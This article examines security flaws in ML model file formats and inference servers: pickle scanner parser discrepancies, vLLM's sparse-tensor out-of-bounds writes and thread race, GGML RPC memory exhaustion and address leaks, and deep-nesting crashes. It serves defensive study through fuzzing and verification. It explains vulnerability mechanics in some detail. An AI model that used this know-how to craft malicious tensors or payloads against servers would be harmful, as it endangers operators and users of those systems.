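Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for dangerous imports and shows warnings on the model's page. All the public scanners known to Applegate and Kellas read the opcodes with `pickletools`, but users normally load the file with `_pickle`. If the two implementations disagree, the scanner may approve a file without examining the objects that `_pickle` will build. Duplicate keys in a safetensors header create a similar disagreement between parsers, but with pickle the attacker's code can run as a result.

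Applegate and Kellas judged that four of the 14 discrepancies could let a malicious file past a scanner, and they built a working example for one. They reported all four to a bug-bounty programme, which paid them $750. CPython's developers have fixed three, but the fixes reach a scanner only when its operator installs a Python version that includes them.

Scanners can also protect against discrepancies that nobody has found yet by treating every file they cannot fully parse as unsafe. An error in `pickletools` then leads to a false alarm rather than a missed attack. Some harmless files will be rejected, because `pickletools` is stricter than the deserialisers in several ways. This approach also doesn't help when `pickletools` and a deserialiser both accept a file but read it differently.

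### What comparison misses

Differential fuzzing suits pickle because it needs no written specification, but it misses flaws that every implementation shares. Before the repair, for example, both of CPython's deserialisers allocated memory for the declared length of the data before reading it. Given a truncated file, both would normally have ended in an error, so PickleFuzzer would have recorded agreement.

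PickleFuzzer would not have generated that file, because its grammar always supplies as many bytes as the declared length. Applegate and Kellas exclude malformed streams from its scope and suggest combining the grammar with mutation and coverage-guided fuzzing, which favours inputs that reach new code. They also exclude differences in time and memory, since the C version is meant to be faster and use fewer resources.

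Even so, PickleFuzzer almost certainly found the memo flaw in its second campaign. The first campaign limited memo numbers to avoid running out of memory. The second removed the limit and found an additional discrepancy, presumably because the C version raised a memory error and the others did not. On a machine with enough memory for the array, all three might have finished without an error, in which case the fuzzer would have reported nothing.

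A fuzzer could find such flaws more reliably by recording each implementation's peak memory and dividing it by the size of the input. A high ratio would be suspicious even if every implementation had the same one. PyTorch's `weights_only` deserialiser would also be worth testing this way, because PyTorch now uses it by default and PickleFuzzer has covered only CPython's three implementations.

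## vLLM: tensors sent by users to an inference server

vLLM is an open-source server for large language models. It lets clients include PyTorch tensors in their requests, which it reads with the same `weights_only` loader that PyTorch uses for checkpoints. That mode restricts what code a tensor file can run, but it doesn't ensure that the tensor is well formed. vLLM's developers needed three repairs to stop malformed tensors from making the server write outside a buffer.

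### Why clients send tensors

A language model normally receives text as a series of token numbers. For each token, it looks up an *embedding*, a row of numbers in a table it learned during training. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that a client can skip this step by sending *prompt embeddings*, a tensor with one row per token. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* says this is useful when another system, such as an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline, has already produced the embeddings.

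Requests to vLLM are JSON text, so the client saves the tensor in PyTorch's file format and encodes the bytes as base64. This is convenient for clients that already use PyTorch, but it exposes the server to every kind of tensor the format can describe.

Embeddings are also much larger than token numbers. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the embeddings for a 1,000-token prompt take 8.2 MB, compared with 4 KB for the token numbers. To make requests smaller, qthequartermasterman (2025), in *[BugFix] Add support for loading prompt embeds tensors serialized on unavailable devices*, added support for *sparse tensors*, which list only the non-zero entries. The simplest layout stores the indices of those entries, their values, and the shape of the full tensor.

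Each non-zero entry in a two-dimensional sparse tensor is stored with two eight-byte indices, so a two-byte number takes 18 bytes. The sparse form is therefore smaller than the dense form only if fewer than one entry in nine is non-zero, and learned embeddings rarely contain that many zeros. qthequartermasterman proposed sparse tensors only for models and inputs "where it makes sense".

### How an index becomes a memory address

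The model needs the full tensor, so vLLM calls PyTorch's `to_dense` function to write it out. Take a sparse tensor of four-byte numbers with these parts:

- indices: (0,1) and (2,0)
- values: 5 and 7
- shape: (3,3)

`to_dense` allocates 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 bytes and fills them with zeros. It then finds the place for each value:

position = row × 3 + column

The 5 goes to position 1 and the 7 to position 6, which gives the rows [0,5,0], [0,0,0] and [7,0,0]. If the client changes the second index and leaves the shape alone, the 7 goes elsewhere:

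| Index | Position | Where the 7 goes |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 6 | Bytes 24–27, the correct place |
| (5,0) | 15 | Bytes 60–63, past the end of the buffer |
| (−1,0) | −3 | 12 bytes before the start of the buffer |
| (0,5) | 5 | Bytes 20–23, inside the buffer but in row 1, column 2 |

The shape alone determines the size of the buffer, and the indices determine where the values go. The client supplies both, and `to_dense` does not perform an *invariant check*, which would confirm that every index is at least zero and smaller than the size of the matching dimension.

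An attacker chooses both the values and the indices, so NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* includes "write-what-where condition" among the flaw's types. An index far outside the shape usually leads to an address the process doesn't own, and the operating system kills the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes code execution only as a possibility. To execute code, an attacker would have to work out how far specific data in the server's memory, such as the address of a function, was from the buffer, and then change that data. None of the public records for the three flaws includes a working exploit.

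### Why PyTorch wasn't checking

According to an earlier OSV advisory, PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off the integrity checks by default. According to a later one, *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), PyTorch made the change around version 2.0 to improve performance.

The two accounts probably refer to different parts of PyTorch. PyTorch's *Add check-sparse-tensor-invariants flag to Context* introduced a switch, off by default, for checking sparse tensors when a program constructs them. An older copy of PyTorch's loading code, in Android's source repository, validates every sparse tensor it loads, whether or not the switch is on. Since version 2.8.0, PyTorch seems to validate loaded tensors only when the switch is on. The release's list of backwards-incompatible changes does not mention this.

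vLLM added its call to `to_dense` in August 2025. The reviewers' comments on the change, including those of an AI reviewer, concerned the tests and not malformed input. The tests in vLLM's repository save random tensors in one dense and three sparse layouts, load them and compare the results. qthequartermasterman had planned a broader property test but dropped it because it interfered with tests that used a GPU. The broader test would probably have missed the flaw too, because it was meant to save and reload valid tensors, like the property test for safetensors.

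PyTorch's performance argument is reasonable for tensors that a program computes itself. The check must read every index, and a training program may construct sparse tensors thousands of times. According to a comment in the older loader, the check for some layouts is an "expensive traversal" that may also require moving data from another device.

Checking the indices adds little time in vLLM. It loads the tensor into ordinary memory, so the check doesn't need to move any data, and `to_dense` reads every index anyway. A 1,000-token prompt with one entry in nine filled has about 455,000 filled entries, which a processor can check in a few milliseconds, far less time than it takes to run the model. The older arrangement, which checked tensors loaded from a file but not those built by the program, was a better default.

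### The first repair: turning the feature off

CVE-2025-62164 affects vLLM from version 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1. Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of the AXION Security Research Team found it. An attacker needs access to the Completions API, one of the two interfaces through which vLLM accepts prompt embeddings.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes this as unauthenticated access, but its severity score of 8.8 is based on an attacker with low privileges. Either can be true, depending on how the server is configured. According to vLLM's *Environment Variables*, the API key setting is empty by default, and without a key anyone who can reach the server may be able to send requests.

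The patch made vLLM reject prompt embeddings unless the operator starts the server with `--enable-prompt-embeds`. It also added a similar option, `--enable-mm-embeds`, for image embeddings, which clients can send in place of an image. The security company Miggo found that the patch added no validation. It therefore fully protects a server with default settings, which never loads the client's tensor, but does not protect a server whose operator enables the feature.

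vLLM responded to CVE-2025-62372, in which embeddings of the wrong shape crash the engine that runs the model, with the same patch. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-62372*, the patch didn't add the missing shape check either. vLLM's documentation still warns that incorrect shapes may crash the engine and tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. On a shared server, operators would have to trust everyone with API access.

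### The second repair: turning the check on

vLLM's advisory of January 2026 acknowledged that the first fix was insufficient and had left the root cause in place. The remaining flaw later became CVE-2026-56340, which affects versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0.

The records differ on which embeddings the flaw affects. The advisory discusses prompt embeddings. VulnCheck's *vLLM* places the missing check in the processing of multimodal embeddings, such as those for images, but lists the prompt-embeddings option as the condition for an attack. Image embeddings have a separate option, so operators of older versions should assume that either option exposes the server.

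The repair used PyTorch's switch. In vLLM's code for prompt embeddings, the function that loads a tensor now does the following:

1. It saves the current state of the switch and turns the switch on.
2. It loads the tensor, and PyTorch raises an error if an index is outside the shape.
3. It confirms that the result is a tensor of an accepted data type and calls `to_dense`.
4. It restores the switch to its saved state.

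This stops the out-of-bounds write as long as nothing else changes the switch between the first step and the end of the check. According to PyTorch's documentation for *check_sparse_tensor_invariants*, the switch applies to all sparse tensor constructors, in both Python and PyTorch's C++ core. It affects the whole process, not just the request that turned it on.

### The third repair: one thread at a time

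A chat request can contain several prompt embeddings, mixed with text. To keep the server responsive while it decodes them, vLLM moved the loading function to a pool of threads, so two tensors could now load at the same time. The result was a *race condition*, a flaw whose effect depends on the order in which concurrent operations happen. Suppose thread A loads a harmless tensor while thread B loads a malformed one:

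| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Switch afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves "off", turns the switch on | | On |
| 2 | | Saves "on", turns the switch on | On |
| 3 | Finishes and restores "off" | | Off |
| 4 | | Loads the malformed tensor without a check | Off |
| 5 | | Calls `to_dense`, which writes outside the buffer | Off |
| 6 | | Restores "on", if the server is still running | On |

This is CVE-2026-73557. MITRE's *vLLM* (2026) lists versions from 0.20.2rc0 up to, but not including, 0.26.0 as affected. The attacker needs access to the Chat Completions API on a server with prompt embeddings enabled. They can supply both tensors in one request, so they don't have to wait for another user's request.

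The order shown in the table leaves the switch on. Later loads then normally save and restore "on", so the check stays active until the server restarts. An attempt that fails in this way can thus protect the server from the next one. But if both threads read the switch before either turns it on, both save "off", and the race remains possible.

The flaws are similar, but their severity scores differ. CVE-2025-62164 received 8.8, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. For CVE-2026-56340, NVD lists a NIST rating that counts only the impact on availability and a VulnCheck rating of high for all three. CVE-2026-73557 received 6.3, with low impact on availability and none on the other two. An attacker must win a race to exploit this last flaw, which justifies a lower score, but the low availability rating is hard to defend because a successful attack leads to the same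 call to `to_dense` and can crash the same process.

The current vLLM code puts a lock around the switch, so only one thread at a time can turn it on, load a tensor and restore it. This prevents the order of events shown in the table. Embeddings now load one at a time, but the thread pool still lets the rest of the server continue.

The lock works only if all code in the process uses it. vLLM's documentation requires all vLLM code that loads embeddings to use it, but PyTorch doesn't enforce this. A plug-in or another library that uses PyTorch's switch directly could still turn off the check while vLLM is loading a tensor.

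### Checking the tensor instead of setting a switch

A tensor's validity depends only on its indices, values and shape, so a check that reads just those gives the same answer whatever other threads are doing. By contrast, saving and restoring a shared setting is reliable only when one use ends before another begins, or when one is nested entirely inside another. Even nesting failed in PyTorch until *Fix a bug in nesting check_sparse_tensor_invariants context managers* corrected it.

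PyTorch also has a `check_invariants` argument that applies to a single constructor call. It doesn't solve vLLM's problem, because the loader calls the constructors itself. According to the commit that introduced the argument, it temporarily overrides the global state, so passing it to one call may still affect other threads.

The older loader came closer to checking each tensor independently, because it passed a tensor's indices, values and shape directly to a validation function. However, it first collected the tensors in a list shared by all threads and cleared the list after each load, so one thread could in principle remove another's tensor before it was checked.

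vLLM could avoid shared state altogether by checking the tensor between loading it and calling `to_dense`. For the simplest layout, it only has to compare the smallest and largest index in each dimension with the shape. The compressed layouts need more complicated checks, but vLLM could refuse them. It could also stop accepting sparse tensors, which would remove this flaw at little cost, since few embeddings are sparse enough to benefit.

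### A valid tensor that is too large

An invariant check doesn't limit memory. A tensor with a single non-zero entry in an enormous shape is valid. As with the Keras files that declare petabytes, a somewhat smaller shape can do more harm, because the machine may grant the request. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a 2.6 KB payload with a shape of 30,000 by 30,000:

30,000 × 30,000 × 4 = 3.6 billion bytes, or about 3.4 GiB

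The amplification factor is about 1.4 million. A limit on request size does not help because the payload is only 2.6 KB. NVIDIA's *Prompt embeddings*, for example, describes a 10 MB limit on the decoded payload in software that passes requests to vLLM.

vLLM now multiplies the number of elements by the bytes per element and compares the result with a limit before it calls `to_dense`. The last multiplication can't overflow, because Python integers grow as needed, but vLLM relies on PyTorch to multiply the dimensions correctly.

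A second check covers memory that PyTorch uses before it returns the tensor to vLLM. PyTorch's current file format is a ZIP archive, so a payload can be a zip bomb. A tensor can also refer to a small part of a much larger block of stored numbers, and PyTorch keeps the whole block in memory. vLLM therefore adds up the unpacked sizes listed in the archive and rejects the payload if the total is above the same limit. It skips this check for payloads that do not start with the ZIP signature, such as those in PyTorch's older format.

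Operators can change the limit with `VLLM_MAX_EMBED_DECODE_BYTES`, and a value of zero turns off both checks. The limit applies to each tensor separately, so the dense results from a chat request with ten tensors can use up to ten times the limit in memory.

A stricter check would compare the tensor's shape with the model's requirements before calling `to_dense`. The server already has the number of values the model uses per token and the maximum number of tokens it accepts. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per token and a maximum of 131,072 tokens, no valid prompt needs more than 1 GiB, and the 30,000-column tensor is invalid whatever its size. The check would reject that tensor without a general memory limit and also catch the wrong shapes that can crash the engine.

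## Fuzzing a tensor server: the GGML RPC protocol

vLLM's clients wrap their tensors in PyTorch files and JSON. llama.cpp includes a server that takes tensors over a plain network connection, in a binary protocol of its own. The server belongs to GGML, the tensor library that llama.cpp runs on, and lets one computer lend its processor or graphics card to a copy of llama.cpp on another. RPC stands for *remote procedure call*. The client sends commands, for example to reserve a buffer or store a tensor in it, and the server carries them out.

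### From a size field to a buffer

Every request starts with one byte for the command and eight bytes for the size of the data that follow, according to Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*. A session opens with the command HELLO, which has no data:

| Position | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `0E` | Command 14, HELLO |
| 1–8 | `00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Size of the data: 0 |

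A response has a size and data but no command byte.

Many commands have data of a fixed size, and the server rejects a request whose size field differs from it. Other commands vary in length, since a tensor can have any number of elements. In July 2025, the server read these with a function named `recv_msg`, which worked as follows:

1. It read the eight-byte size.
2. It resized a buffer to that size.
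3. It waited for that many bytes of data.

Step 2 also fills the new space with zeros, so it uses the memory immediately. A client that sends HELLO and then the first nine bytes of a request declaring 32 GiB has sent 18 bytes, an amplification factor of about 1.9 billion. If the client then stops sending, the memory stays in use while the connection is open, because the function doesn't limit how long the server waits.

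If the operating system refuses a larger request, the function catches the resulting exception and returns an error. But a vector of bytes cannot exceed 2⁶³ − 1 elements in the common C++ libraries, and a larger size raises a different exception, `length_error`, which the function does not catch. That exception terminates the server unless another part of the program catches it.

An older copy of the client code resizes its buffer to the size given in the server's response, so a malicious server could exhaust a client's memory in the same way.

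### Coverage-guided fuzzing, step by step

Random bytes alone rarely get past a program's first check, so *coverage-guided* fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer use the program's own behaviour to decide which inputs to develop further. The compiler inserts a counter at each branch of the program, and the fuzzer then repeats this loop:

1. It picks an input from its *corpus*, a collection that may start with a few valid samples.
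2. It mutates the input by flipping bits, inserting extreme numbers, deleting or repeating blocks, or joining two inputs together.
3. It runs the program on the result and reads the counters.
4. If the input reached a new branch, or repeated a known branch a new number of times, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. Otherwise it discards the input.
5. If the program failed, it saves the input for a developer.

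When an input's first byte happens to match a command, the RPC server enters that command's code. The fuzzer keeps that input and can later mutate the rest of the message, so it does not need a description of the protocol.

*SpecFuzz* (2019) defines coverage as the share of the program's branches that ran at least once. It also notes that a fuzzer never tests a function that the *harness* does not call. The harness is the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. The counters that guide AFL++, a successor to AFL, do not show which functions the fuzzer reached. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) therefore recommends measuring coverage separately, improving the harness where the fuzzer is stuck, and fuzzing again.

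Because memory errors may not crash a program immediately, fuzzing usually relies on *sanitizers*, extra checks that the compiler adds. AddressSanitizer surrounds each allocation with forbidden bytes and stops the program if it touches them. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined. Rogers found memory flaws in the JSON library cJSON that caused a crash only with both sanitizers on and compiler optimisation off. Neither sanitizer normally reports the wrapped sizes from the GGUF loader, because C defines the result of unsigned overflow. AddressSanitizer stops the program only later, when the program uses the undersized buffer.

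To catch memory exhaustion and hangs, libFuzzer by default reports a failure if a run uses more than 2,048 MB of memory or takes more than 1,200 seconds. That time limit is far too long for a server, where an input that occupies a thread for ten minutes is already a problem.

The fuzzer can also *minimise* a failing input by removing pieces as long as the failure persists. Minimising a corpus means dropping inputs whose branches other inputs already cover.

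### Rohlf's harness

OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, already had fuzzers for llama.cpp, but Rohlf noticed that none targeted the RPC code and wrote one that did, using libFuzzer.

Network servers are often awkward to fuzz, because they expect a client at the other end of a connection. The main loop of the GGML server takes an open *socket*, one end of a connection, as an argument. The operating system function `socketpair` creates two connected sockets within a single process, so the harness can play the client and still let libFuzzer read the branch counters. For each input, it does the following:

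1. It creates a pair of sockets.
2. It writes HELLO to one end, followed by the fuzzer's bytes.
3. It closes that end for writing, so the server reaches the end of the data instead of waiting for more.
4. It passes the other end to the server's main loop, which processes the bytes as commands.
5. It catches any exception that leaves the loop, then closes both sockets.

This design is fast and simple, but steps 3 and 5 hide failures that the real server can have. Step 3 prevents the server from waiting forever for data that a client has promised, and step 5 catches the `length_error` that could terminate a real server. Catching exceptions keeps a fuzzer running, but it is best to be able to turn this off. *Specialized Harnesses*, the documentation of a later fuzzing project for AI software, describes a setting that does so for one of its harnesses.

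### Shallow crashes in front of deeper code

The fuzzer crashed the server immediately, at first by sending commands in the wrong order. A client normally sends ALLOC_BUFFER first, and the server returns an identifier for the new buffer. Later commands that store, fetch or copy a tensor must include this identifier. If it was wrong or missing, the server followed a null pointer and crashed. Rohlf submitted a fix. Rohlf's Mac also froze and restarted several times during fuzzing with Apple's Metal graphics interface turned on.

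The next obstacle was `recv_msg`. A mutated size field is nearly always enormous, because a random eight-byte number has a 255 in 256 chance of being above 72 petabytes. The fuzzer therefore kept stopping at the same line and did not test the code after it. Rohlf says that sizes near or above 2 GiB are likely to make the vector throw an exception. But a vector on a 64-bit machine can be much larger than 2 GiB, so the threshold more likely comes from libFuzzer's memory limit. libFuzzer also checks individual allocations and ends the process before the server's own error handling runs.

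Rohlf got past some of these failures by setting a fixed size limit, but warned that such limits probably wouldn't work in production. A legitimate request can contain a tensor of several gigabytes. The server could instead grow the buffer as data arrives, as CPython now does for pickles, or read the tensor's description first and compare the declared size with the buffer the client has reserved.

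Neither repair would stop a hostile client from exhausting the server's memory, because ALLOC_BUFFER exists to reserve memory at a client's request. Preventing this would require a quota for each client or a rule that only trusted clients may connect.

*Specialized Harnesses* uses a similar workaround for GGUF, called an "OOM wall" (for "out of memory"). Before parsing begins, two of its harnesses reject any file with more than 10,000 tensors or 10,000 metadata entries. This keeps the fuzzer running but prevents it from finding slow inputs, such as the file with a million tensors whose names the loader compares pair by pair. At 10,000 tensors, the loader makes only about 50 million comparisons, which take well under a second if most of the names differ near the start.

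Even with the shallow crashes out of the way, Rohlf's harness has difficulty reaching code that needs a valid buffer. It writes the whole input before the server responds, so the fuzzer would have to guess the buffer identifier that the server returns. A harness that reads each response and inserts the identifier into the next command would get further, but it would need some protocol-specific code. The RPC harness in *Specialized Harnesses* has a little of this code. It applies modulo 96 to the number that selects a tensor operation, so every mutation selects one within the valid range.

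### The addresses that o4-mini missed

Rohlf used OpenAI's o4-mini for most of the research and found that it sped up the analysis but missed even obvious flaws. One was that the server converted each buffer's pointer to a number and sent it to the client as the buffer's identifier, which revealed the buffer's address in the server's memory.

Operating systems use *address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) to place a program's data at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which addresses to target. A server that discloses its own addresses weakens this defence. Rohlf spotted the suspicious conversions by reading the code and then asked o4-mini about them, but the model did not identify the disclosure. Fuzzing would not have found it either, because sanitizers do not check whether a program sends out its addresses.

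In the function that Rohlf quotes, the server looks up the client's number in its set of known buffers before using it, so a client can't invent an address there. The flaw is that the function discloses addresses. Rohlf proposes giving each buffer a random number and keeping a table that maps these numbers to buffers. Other fields in the tensor descriptions still disclosed addresses.

Later models are much better at this kind of work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models the source code of older versions of four projects, including the database SQLite and the image library image-png. The code contained 21 known logic bugs. The models reviewed it and submitted inputs to demonstrate the bugs they found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 five and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen.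 The newer models recalled many of the older bugs from training, which inflates their scores, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

In the same test, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 bugs by reviewing code and none by fuzzing. When the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to obey, it found 20 by code review and one by fuzzing. This comparison favours code review because logic bugs usually produce a wrong answer without a crash for the fuzzer to detect. The RPC server's null pointers and oversized buffers are much easier to find by fuzzing.

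### The server since 2025

Most of the published flaws in the server concern how it rebuilds a tensor from a client's description. In 2024, the server did not check the data type in that description, so an invalid type made it read outside a table of type sizes. OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) lists build b3561 as the fix. Malformed messages could still crash the server, so a later llama.cpp change, *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling*, added another check of the type and replaced several aborts with ordinary errors.

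CVE-2026-34159 was far more serious. A tensor description contains a buffer identifier and an address for the tensor's data, and the server checked the address only if the identifier matched a known buffer. Red Hat (2026) reports that a client with no password could read and write any part of the server's memory by sending a tensor with an identifier of 0 in a GRAPH_COMPUTE command, until build b8492 fixed the flaw. The code in GitHub's advisory suggests that an unknown identifier had the same effect, because the server replaced it with a null pointer and skipped the check.

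Rohlf's harness could in principle have reached this code, since the attack needs no valid buffer, but the fuzzer would first have had to produce a consistent graph by mutation. According to the advisory, ALLOC_BUFFER and a related command also disclosed addresses, which made it possible for an attacker to run code. Rohlf had described both disclosures in July 2025, so the server evidently still had them months later.

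Rapid7 lists another flaw, CVE-2026-86317, in versions up to 0.4.0. A client can abort the server by sending tensor dimensions that fail an assertion in the same function. The GitHub issue for it closed automatically because of inactivity. None of these repairs changes how `recv_msg` handles a declared size.

By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, but users have to change that setting to let it serve other machines, which is its purpose. llama.cpp's *Merge commit from fork* added a warning to the documentation that the server is fragile and insecure and should never run on an open network. Rohlf agrees and notes that the server has no authentication and no sandbox to contain an attack.

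### What OSS-Fuzz covers in llama.cpp

In April 2026, OSS-Fuzz still had no fuzzer for the RPC server. OpenSSF's *Fuzz introspector* (2026), an automatic coverage report, lists six fuzzers for llama.cpp. It estimates which functions each fuzzer could reach from the structure of the code, then records how many of these ran:

| Fuzzer | What it tests | Reachable functions | Share that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
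| `fuzz_apply_template` | Formatting of chat messages | 17 | 70.6% |
| `fuzz_json_to_grammar` | Conversion of JSON schemas to grammars | 675 | 76.3% |
| `fuzz_grammar` | Parsing of grammars | 285 | 14.4% |
| `fuzz_load_model` | Loading of a model file | 1,103 | 5.5% |
| `fuzz_structured` | Loading of a model file with more structure | 1,103 | 5.5% |
| `fuzz_inference` | Loading and running a model | 1,521 | 22.7% |

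The model-loading fuzzers are the most relevant to malformed checkpoints, but `fuzz_load_model` runs little of the code it could reach. It never executed 7,580 of its 7,681 reachable call sites. A single obstacle blocks 7,449 of them, including the calls that allocate memory for tensors. The fuzzer ran 56 functions, fewer than the 81 it could reach in the GGUF reader alone. `fuzz_structured` has the same main obstacle and also ran 56 functions.

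`fuzz_inference` reached more functions, 232, but ran less than 5% of the lines in the function that reads a model's settings. Much of that function is separate code for each model architecture, so adding a few sample files for different architectures would probably raise that percentage.

The coverage report also recommends fuzzing three more functions, which would bring 51% of the project's functions within reach. None of the three is in the RPC server, because the tool selects targets by the amount and complexity of the code they lead to, without considering whether strangers can send them input. A developer who follows the recommendations could therefore raise coverage considerably and still leave the network protocol untested.

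### Feedback that rewards memory and time

Coverage feedback rarely leads a fuzzer towards wasteful inputs, because a wasteful run often takes the same branches as an efficient one. In `recv_msg`, a message that declares a size of 1 KB runs the same code as one that declares 1 MB, so a fuzzer that already has the first will discard the second. Counting how many times each branch runs helps a little, but AFL and libFuzzer group all counts of 128 or more together, so they can't distinguish a loop that runs 200 times from one that runs 200 million times.

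Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups changed which inputs a fuzzer keeps. SlowFuzz (2017) keeps an input if it makes the program do more work than earlier inputs did. PerfFuzz, by Lemieux and colleagues (2018), tracks each branch separately and keeps an input if it runs any one branch more often than before. This helps the search move from one slow loop to another. MemLock, by Wen and colleagues (2020), also keeps inputs that allocate more memory or nest function calls more deeply.

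| Tool | Tested on | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SlowFuzz* | Programs including bzip2 and the regular-expression library PCRE | Coverage-guided generation | More than 100% better at finding slow inputs |
| PerfFuzz | Libraries for images, compression and XML | SlowFuzz | Ran the busiest branch 5 to 69 times as often |
| MemLock | 14 widely used programs | AFL, PerfFuzz and four others | Found more memory-consumption bugs; 15 new CVE numbers |

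These results are now historical, since the fuzzers compared have changed a great deal. Two related tools tested Java programs. *Badger* (2018) combined fuzzing with *symbolic execution*, which works out mathematically what input would make a program take a given branch. It favoured branches that increased resource use. *HotFuzz* (2020) tested individual methods in a modified Java environment that measured their resource use, then reran the suspicious cases in a normal environment to confirm them.

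Fuzzers seldom need resource feedback to find false declared sizes. A random value in a size field is usually large enough to exceed an ordinary memory limit on the first attempt, as Rohlf's fuzzer showed. Resource feedback is more useful when resource use builds up gradually. In the GGUF loader, each extra tensor adds a few more name comparisons without reaching any new code, so coverage feedback doesn't favor inputs with more tensors. A fuzzer with PerfFuzz's feedback would keep each longer list of tensors and might eventually produce one that takes minutes to check.

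Recent projects have worked on other parts of the fuzzing loop. *RandSet* (2026) uses random selection to shrink the corpus when the fuzzer chooses its next input. It cites SlowFuzz and MemLock but does not use memory or time as feedback. CERT Polska (2026) is developing fuzzlab, still a proof of concept, in which a language model helps run the fuzzing campaign. An operator supplies the source code and a single command, and the system checks the environment before starting the fuzzers. Either approach could be combined with resource feedback, because both allow a different rule for which inputs to keep.

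### Proofs for 123 libraries

Unlike fuzzing, which can test only a sample of the possible inputs, a proof can cover all of them. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Rohlf co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

The project started from existing fuzzing harnesses. A harness already passes any sequence of bytes to the library, so it can be the basis for a mathematical statement about every sequence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, which total about 180 million lines according to Smith's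 *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A separate program, Rocq, checks each step, so nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude's reasoning.

RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Claude found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, repaired the bugs it found, and produced new proofs for the repaired code. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with almost 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer with libFuzzer's default settings would probably miss it, because the run would exceed the memory limit that exposes exhaustion before it reached the bug.

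A similar proof for a model loader would be valuable, because most of the malicious files in the earlier cases are far smaller than 64 MB, but it would not cover real checkpoints of many gigabytes. The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux, so they would not cover vLLM's race between two threads.

They do not limit memory use either. Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only memory that belongs to it. A program that reserves 40 GB in response to an 18-byte message, fills it with zeros and then releases it is memory-safe. If the modelled computer has enough memory, the program also exits normally. A proof that it exits rules out an endless loop but does not limit how long the program can run.

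To rule out exhaustion, somebody would have to state and prove a separate property, for example

peak memory ≤ a + b × input length

where *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. No such proof exists for the `recv_msg` of July 2025, because the statement is false. It could hold for a reader that enlarges its buffer only as data arrive. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that choosing these has become the hard part now that AI can write much of the proof.

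*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in the proof language Lean. The library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GiB returns the original. Like the property tests for safetensors, this theorem covers only well-formed files, because the compressor never produces malformed ones.

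A Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the library more than 105 million times. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. But a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program by declaring several exabytes of compressed data. The archive parser, which no theorems covered, passed the declared size to Lean's function for reading files, and that function tried to allocate that much memory.

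With the largest possible declared size, the result was memory corruption. Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program, adds 24 bytes for an array's own records before allocating it:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

The sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the rest of the file into them. The proofs could not rule out this flaw, because every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime is correct.

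## Deep nesting: limits in Protocol Buffers, Cap'n Proto and FlatBuffers

Most of the malicious inputs described so far relied on a false or enormous number. A deeply nested message can crash the program that reads it by filling the call stack, even if every size it declares is correct. A recursion limit takes only a few lines of code, but developers have to apply it on every code path, and they have repeatedly missed one.

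### How deep a message has to be

A recursive reader keeps one record, called a *stack frame*, for each unfinished level, so it runs out of stack at a depth of about

stack size ÷ bytes per level

A crash in llama.cpp gives a realistic value for the bytes per level. Many GGUF files contain a *chat template*, a short program in the template language Jinja that formats a conversation as text for the model. According to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp Jinja2 Template Parser Stack Overflow PoC*, llama.cpp's template parser handled 5,000 nested `if` blocks but crashed at 5,500. The main thread of a Linux program normally has 8 MiB of stack, so each level probably took about 1.6 KB. The same parser would fail much sooner on a smaller stack:

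| Thread | Usual stack size | Approximate depth at 1.6 KB per level |
|---|---|---|
| Main thread on Linux | 8 MiB | 5,200 |
| Main thread on Windows | 1 MiB | 660 |
| Additional thread on macOS | 512 KiB | 330 |
| Additional thread on Alpine Linux | 128 KiB | 80 |

On Alpine Linux, even a recursion limit of 100 would not protect this parser in an additional thread.

An application that uses only llama.cpp's core library can load the model without parsing the template, because the parser is in a helper library that llama.cpp's own programs share. The reporter, however, believes the file crashes any llama.cpp application that loads it.

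A nested GGUF file causes a milder failure in Python. llama.cpp's C++ loader rejects arrays inside arrays, but the project's separate Python reader accepts them. *GGUF Recursive Array DoS (CWE-674)*, a report on Hugging Face, states that the reader's function `_get_field_parts` calls itself for each inner array and has no depth limit. The report describes a 13 KB file with 1,100 nested arrays, which is consistent with the 12 bytes each array needs, four for the element type and eight for the count.

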